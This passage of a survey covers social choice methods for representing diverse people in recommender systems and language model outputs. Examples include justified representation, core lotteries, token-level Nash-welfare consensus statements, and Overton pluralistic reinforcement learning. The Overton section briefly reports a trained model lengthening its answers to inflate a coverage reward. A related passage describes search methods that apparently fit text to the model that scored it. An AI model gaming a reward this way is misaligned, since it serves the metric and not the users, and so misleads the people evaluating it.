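*Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) makes a related comparison for systems that recommend books or games. Users arrive one at a time, and the system receives their ratings only for the items it recommends. Ratings are more informative than comparisons, so this setting separates the problem of overlapping groups from that of unknown stakes.

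Ignoring groups causes a loss that more data cannot remove. Suppose two thirds of users value only one item and the other third value only another. A system that recommends a single item without any information about the user can do no better than always recommend the majority's item, which loses a third of the achievable value on every round. Ling and Ziani prove that some constant loss occurs whenever the best recommendations for the population are not the best for one of the groups.

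Fitting every intersection separately removes this loss in the long run. An intersection's total shortfall grows roughly as the square root of the number of its users who have arrived, so the shortfall per user shrinks towards zero. For a group spread over H intersections, the bound on total shortfall is about √H times as large as for a single intersection, or 16 times as large with 256 intersections. In the worst case, any method's shortfall grows at least as fast as the square root of the group's arrivals, but it is unknown whether the extra √H factor is necessary.

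The alternative is to pool data by group, keeping one set of statistics per group instead of one per intersection. The researchers tested two ways of doing this. Inner–Outer follows the recommendations of whichever of the user's groups looks most promising, while Group–Item can combine items favoured by different groups. Neither has a general guarantee, because a group's average ratings depend on which of its intersections supplied them.

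The better approach depended on how the intersections' preferences were related to those of their groups:

- In a simulation with eight Goodreads book clubs, members of several clubs had the average of those clubs' tastes. Group–Item had the lowest shortfall for both common and rare intersections. Inner–Outer did equally well when recommending one book, but with five it eventually fell behind separate fitting on common intersections.
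- In a simulation based on BoardGameGeek ratings, the preferences of each intersection came from the ratings of the people in it. Fitting each intersection separately was usually at least as good as pooling, and often better.

The Goodreads result is unsurprising because the researchers designed the simulated tastes to have the relationship that pooling relies on. The BoardGameGeek ratings are more realistic in this respect, but the researchers removed universally liked games, which increases the benefit of adapting to users.

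The running example is more like the board games. Young people do best with A and rural people with B, but young rural people like D best. Averaging the preferences of the two larger groups would not reveal this. A developer with enough young rural annotators should learn their preferences separately. For intersections with little data, the developer can use the larger groups as a starting point.

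### What the group guarantee leaves open

GLHF requires each user's group memberships both in training and when answering. A system with accounts may have this information, but it can treat someone who is logged out or doesn't disclose their age only as a member of their known groups. In the coffee study, people who had not reported an attribute belonged to the group of everyone but not to the groups defined by that attribute.

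The guarantee also covers only the groups that the developers name. In the running example, suppose the policy gives A to young urban people and B to everyone else. No fixed lottery then has an advantage over it in any of the four named groups. But young rural people, whose favourite is D, and old urban people, whose favourite is C, both get B, which provides two thirds of the utility that their favourite would. The developers can name these intersections as groups too, but they then need enough comparisons from each.

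Even the population as a whole needs to be included as a group. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally large sets of people, all of whom value one response at 1 and another at 0. One group contains the first two sets, and the other the last two. If only the middle set gets the good response, each group receives half of its best possible welfare, but the population receives only a third, because the middle set counts towards both groups. Adding a group that contains everyone solves this problem.

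The benchmark can be low too. If half of a group values only one answer and the other half values only another, the group's best fixed lottery gives an average utility of ½. A policy can match this by serving one half perfectly and the other not at all. A distortion of 1 can therefore mean a lower average utility for a divided group than for a united one. Minimum welfare levels, like those in Wojtowicz and colleagues' framework, set an absolute standard instead, but developers have to decide how high to set them.

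A policy can give every group good welfare without giving each group influence in proportion to its size. The policy in the last column of the earlier table answers A 40% of the time and B 60%. If we credit each answer to the people who like it best, urban people get 40% of the answers although they are 60% of the population. The random dictatorship gives every group its proportional share, but its distortion is 2 for rural people. In GLHF, a group's size affects how many comparisons the guarantee requires, but the same kind of benchmark applies to a group of 10% and a group of 60%.

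## One written answer meant to represent everyone

The methods described so far mostly choose among existing answers. Language models can also write new text, and one text can state several views side by side or offer a compromise that nobody had proposed. Social choice theory has two guarantees that suit this task and don't require developers to name any groups. Justified representation applies to a set of statements, and the core applies to a lottery or a single outcome.

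### Justified representation for a set of statements

Suppose k statements must represent n people. Justified representation, an axiom from committee elections, requires that if at least n/k people all approve of the same statement, at least one of them approves of something in the chosen set. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) adapted this idea to free-text opinions. Their stronger version, balanced justified representation, matches each person to one statement and gives every statement the same number of people, apart from rounding. It also requires that, for any group of at least n/k people and any level of satisfaction θ, if everyone in the group would value some statement that could be written at θ or more, at least one of them is matched to a statement they value at θ or more.

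The axiom requires only one satisfied member of the group, but it implies that fewer than n/k members can have matches worth less than θ. If n/k members had such matches, they would violate the axiom on their own.

A simple process satisfies the axiom. In each round, it finds the statement and the n/k remaining people for which the lowest value any of those people gives the statement is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the set and removes those people. This works because if a group of n/k people all value some statement at θ or more, they are all still present in the round when the first of them is removed. The process could have chosen that statement for the group, so everyone it removes in that round, including the group's first member, must value the chosen statement at θ or more.

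In the running example, suppose again that people value their first to last choices at 3, 2, 1 and 0. With five places, each statement stands for 20% of the population. The process chooses A twice for young urban people, B once for old rural people and C once for old urban people. The remaining 20% is half old rural people and half young rural people, who value B at 3 and 2 respectively, so B also fills the fifth place. With ten places, the set has four As, three Bs, two Cs and one D.

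In practice, a language model has to write new statements and predict how much each person would like them. Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion and used GPT-4o to produce five statements. They asked 100 other residents to rate the statements, then matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A single prompt asking GPT-4o for five representative statements did almost as well, with 78.

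### Why always answering B is in the core

A lottery is in the core if no coalition could do better with its proportional share of the probability. A coalition with share s of the population may propose another lottery, but it gets that lottery only with probability s and otherwise gets nothing, which counts as zero utility. The coalition blocks the original lottery p if it can find a lottery q such that

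s · uᵢ(q) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every member i, with a strict inequality for at least one

Always answering B gives old rural people a utility of 3 and everyone else a utility of 2. Old rural people can't get more than 3, and the only coalition that would give them as much is the whole population always choosing B. That coalition would make no one better off, so any blocking coalition must come from the other 70%.

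No coalition can block B. A coalition smaller than two thirds of the population would fail because even its members' favourite answer, worth 3, would bring them less than 2 on average. A larger coalition must include people from all three remaining intersections. With at most 70% of the probability, each member would need a lottery worth at least 2/0.7, or about 2.86. But A, B and C each give one young urban and one old urban person a total of 4, and D gives them nothing, so they cannot both get 2.86.

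Judged by share of outputs, always answering B does very badly, since 70% of people never get their favourite answer. The proportional mix of answers matches every group's share, but the whole population would block it, because always answering B makes nobody worse off and most people better off. The set of ten statements can be proportional without this loss because each person can look for their own statement and ignore the others.

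Both definitions cover every possible coalition without referring to age or place, so they include young people, young rural people and groups that no survey records. But they protect a coalition only to the extent that its members want something in common. Young people are half the population, but they disagree about A and D, so they have no joint claim to either. A small intersection without allies also gets little. With five statements, for example, young rural people are too few to claim one for D.

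The core also depends on how strongly people feel. If young urban people valued B at less than 1.2, they would block it on their own, because a 40% chance of A is worth 1.2 to them. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten doesn't change the core, so nobody has to compare utilities between people. But the core depends on the ratios among each person's own utilities and on what counts as zero, and pairwise choices reveal neither without further assumptions.

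*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for single statements that needs only rankings. A coalition with share s of the population can block a statement if all its members prefer more than a fraction 1 − s of the possible alternatives to it. Suppose A, B, C and D are equally likely alternatives. Old rural people, who are 30% of the population, can block A because they prefer the other three answers, which make up 75% of the alternatives and exceed the 70% threshold. The 80% who prefer B to C can block C, and urban people can block D, so only B passes the test.

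This test depends on the distribution of alternatives. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority. Chooi and colleagues show that the voting rule in the Habermas Machine, which drafts common-ground statements, would choose the insulting summary if a slight majority preferred it. Under their test, the minority can block that summary because they prefer 99% of the alternatives to it.

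### Writing a consensus statement token by token

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply these ideas while a language model is writing a statement, instead of voting on finished ones. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Blair and Larson represent each participant by a language model prompted with that person's opinion. A participant's reward for a token is the probability their model gives it, and their utility for a whole statement is the product of these probabilities, which equals the chance that their model would write exactly that statement.

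The possible statements form a tree that branches at each token. The method finds the lottery over complete statements that maximizes the product of everyone's expected utilities, known as Nash welfare. (The Nash Lottery of Heitzig and Simmons also maximizes this product.) To write the text, the model chooses each next token with the following probability:

total probability of statements that continue with this token / total probability of statements that begin with the text so far

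Multiplying these fractions along a branch gives back the statement's original probability, so writing token by token reproduces the lottery.

We can show that this lottery, p, is in the core by shifting a little probability from it to any other lottery q. The logarithm of the product then changes in proportion to the population's average of uᵢ(q)/uᵢ(p), minus 1. Since p maximizes the product, this average cannot exceed 1. If a coalition with share s could use q to block p, the ratio would be at least 1/s for all its members and higher for some, so the coalition alone would bring the average above s · 1/s = 1, which is impossible. In the running example, the average ratios relative to B are 0.75 for A, 0.70 for C and 0.25 for D, all below 1, which confirms that always answering B maximizes the product.

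Blair and Larson tested this on artificial trees with three choices at each of four steps, which gives 81 possible statements. No coalition could improve on the Nash lottery, but some could improve on a uniform lottery and on the statement with the highest total utility, with gains that grew as preferences became more polarized. But a 50-token statement with three choices per token would have about 7 × 10²³ versions. Grouping tokens into larger chunks reduces this number, but the guarantee then covers only the remaining statements, and the loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large.

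For a single statement, the researchers use an egalitarian objective instead. They score each statement by the lowest log-probability that any participant's model assigns to it, and look for the statement with the highest score. This gives one dissenter as much influence as 99 people who agree, whereas Nash welfare takes into account how many people hold each view. The egalitarian objective also has no core guarantee. The researchers use two search methods. Beam search keeps the four best partial statements at each step, while lookahead tries every short continuation and adds the first token of the best one.

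The main test used three questions: whether we live in a golden age of democracy, whether the UK's ties to Europe should be stronger or weaker, and whether it is okay to use animals for food. Each had four or five participants. A second test used five other issues. The table gives each statement's perplexity for the worst-off participant, which measures how unlikely the text is under that participant's model. For the last column, GPT-4.1 ranked six statements on behalf of each participant, and the figure is the worst rank each statement received. Lower is better throughout.

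| Method | Main test, scored by the model that wrote the text | Second test, scored by the model that wrote the text | Second test, scored by another model | Second test, worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Lookahead | 4.18 | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of four drafts (five in second test) | 6.35 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Best of 50 drafts | – | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
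| Habermas Machine procedure | 9.67 | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

The search methods did best in the main test, where the same model wrote and scored the text. In the second test, when another model did the scoring, both did worse than picking the best of five drafts. Part of their advantage in the main test therefore probably came from fitting the text to the model that scored it.

The participants agreed on two of the three main questions. All five wanted close ties with Europe, and all four accepted eating animals. They disagreed about democracy, and beam search produced a statement that we are *not* living in a golden age, although two of the five had said we are. A model can evidently assign high probability to a sentence that the person it represents rejects.

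### Training one model to state several viewpoints

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train a model to include several views in every answer, without being asked. The model first lists its perspectives and then summarizes them for the user. The reward has three parts:

- Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that the list matches. Each item can match only one reference, so a vague sentence cannot count several times.
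- Uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives divided by the number listed.
- A small format reward, worth at most 0.2, encourages a consistent layout.

Coverage can add up to 1.5 points to an answer's reward, and uniqueness up to 0.3. During training, the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the average for that prompt. Without the uniqueness reward, the answers kept getting longer, which the researchers interpret as the model adding text to raise coverage.

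The references come from ValuePrism, a dataset of 218,000 values, rights and duties connected to 31,000 situations. A language model wrote these perspectives, and people reviewed them. Fu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and used another model to ensure each situation had at least five perspectives.

The table shows how well the answers covered the reference perspectives on held-out situations (out of 100) and how they scored on an adjusted version of OvertonBench (out of 1). *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes OvertonBench as measuring coverage based on human judgments, but Fu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

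| Model | Reference coverage | OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted to give several views | 21.2 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 45.6 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training helped both small models. But their large lead over GPT-5.4 on the researchers' own data disappeared on OvertonBench, so some of that lead may have come from learning the style and typical content of the references.

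### Bland compromises

A text written to satisfy everyone can end up vague. In a further test, Blair and Larson summarized what 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, wanted for their area. The beam search statement, about pressing issues, better infrastructure and an inclusive community, scored 3.29 (lower is better). The Habermas Machine statement, which mentioned traffic cameras, arts education and tenants' rights, scored much worse, at 14.08. This is one example, but it suggests that the measure can favour generic text, much as critics of the Borda count fear that the method favours bland options.

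A set of statements can also be bland, depending on the axiom used to choose it. Suppose two statements must represent two people. Each person has a specific statement worth 3 to them and 0 to the other, and two vague statements are worth 2 each to both people. If each person adds up the value of every statement in the set, both get 4 from the vague pair and only 3 from the specific pair. Fish and colleagues match each person to only one statement partly to avoid this, and their axiom selects the specific pair.

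The core is too strong a requirement for such sets, because sometimes no set satisfies it. Suppose six people in two separate trios need three statements, so any two people are entitled to one. At least one trio gets no more than one statement. Suppose its first member likes α best and γ second, the second likes β and then α, and the third likes γ and then β. If the trio gets only α, the second and third members both prefer β. If it gets only β, two members prefer γ, and if it gets only γ, two prefer α.

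### False balance

Fu and colleagues' coverage reward counts every perspective equally, so an answer to the running example would get full credit even if it gave D as much room as A. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) show in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* that plain justified representation has the same weakness. If nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite, a set with one equally long statement for each side satisfies justified representation but misrepresents the group.

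Their solution gives each person an equal share of the total length, and a group can combine its members' shares to include a statement. The nine people then control 90% of the text. In a 100-word answer to the running example, young rural people would have ten words for D.

In tests on three sets of drug reviews and the Bowling Green data, the researchers looked for statements that a large enough group would prefer to its own. Between 5% and 19% of the statements they checked met this condition, compared with 13% to 65% when GPT-4o wrote the whole set from one prompt. The evaluation also relied on GPT-4o to estimate people's preferences, so it did not measure what the people themselves thought.

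An answer can divide its words fairly and still include opinions that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers have to check validity as well as coverage, because adding such opinions can make a model appear more pluralistic. Rewriting the statements as one flowing text can also change how much weight each opinion gets. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) used proportionality measures to audit a summary of public comments and found that the summary represented them unevenly.

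### Simulated people

All these methods rely on a model's predictions of what people would think. In Fish and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, GPT-4o correctly predicted which was higher 87% of the time. Blair and Larson found that their participants' models predicted real ratings only weakly, though better when the models had more of the person's text.

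Boehmer and colleagues prove that if predictions can be off by β, the guarantee weakens by 2β, and no method can avoid this. With an error of one rating level, a group can therefore miss out on a statement two levels better than its own. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) warns that models may predict preferences less accurately for people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or in other languages. Some intersections of groups could then be badly represented even though the guarantee holds for the predicted preferences.

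*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that consult simulated people whenever a user asks a contentious question. The system selects a few people from a large pool, and a model combines their responses. According to the paper's formula, a pool of about 9,000 randomly chosen people is enough to represent eight billion with ten responses, if a coalition may need to be four percentage points larger than its fair size. (The paper gives the 9,000 figure for three points, but its formula requires about 16,000 in that case.) The guarantee also allows the responses to match each coalition's views less closely.

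The experiments tested whether the selected simulations represented the rest of the pool, not whether the pool represented real people. Even by this standard, the method succeeded less often as the number of responses rose from three to ten. Kraiczy and colleagues suggest that smaller groups may be more sensitive to prediction errors. They leave the last step, writing the final answer, to future work.

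Fish and colleagues propose a check for important decisions in which participants vote on the generated statements and on statements written by other participants. The organisers would reject the generated set if one of the participants' statements revealed a violation. This is practical for a public consultation, but a chatbot cannot hold a vote before each reply.

### When the model has to act

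Sometimes the model cannot list views. For example, a model that moderates a forum has to remove a post or leave it up. Suppose 60% of people want it removed and 40% want it to stay, and each side values its preferred outcome at 1 and the other at 0. The only lottery in the core removes the post 60% of the time. Any fixed decision falls outside the core because it gives one side nothing, when that side's proportional share would give it something. But using a lottery means treating identical posts differently.

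A third option, such as adding a warning label to the post, can solve the problem. If everyone values the label at 0.7, always adding it is in the core, because the larger side could get only 0.6 on its own and no mix of removing and keeping the post would give both sides 0.7. Language models may be able to suggest such options. If no such option exists, the developers still have to choose between a lottery and a rule that always favours one side.
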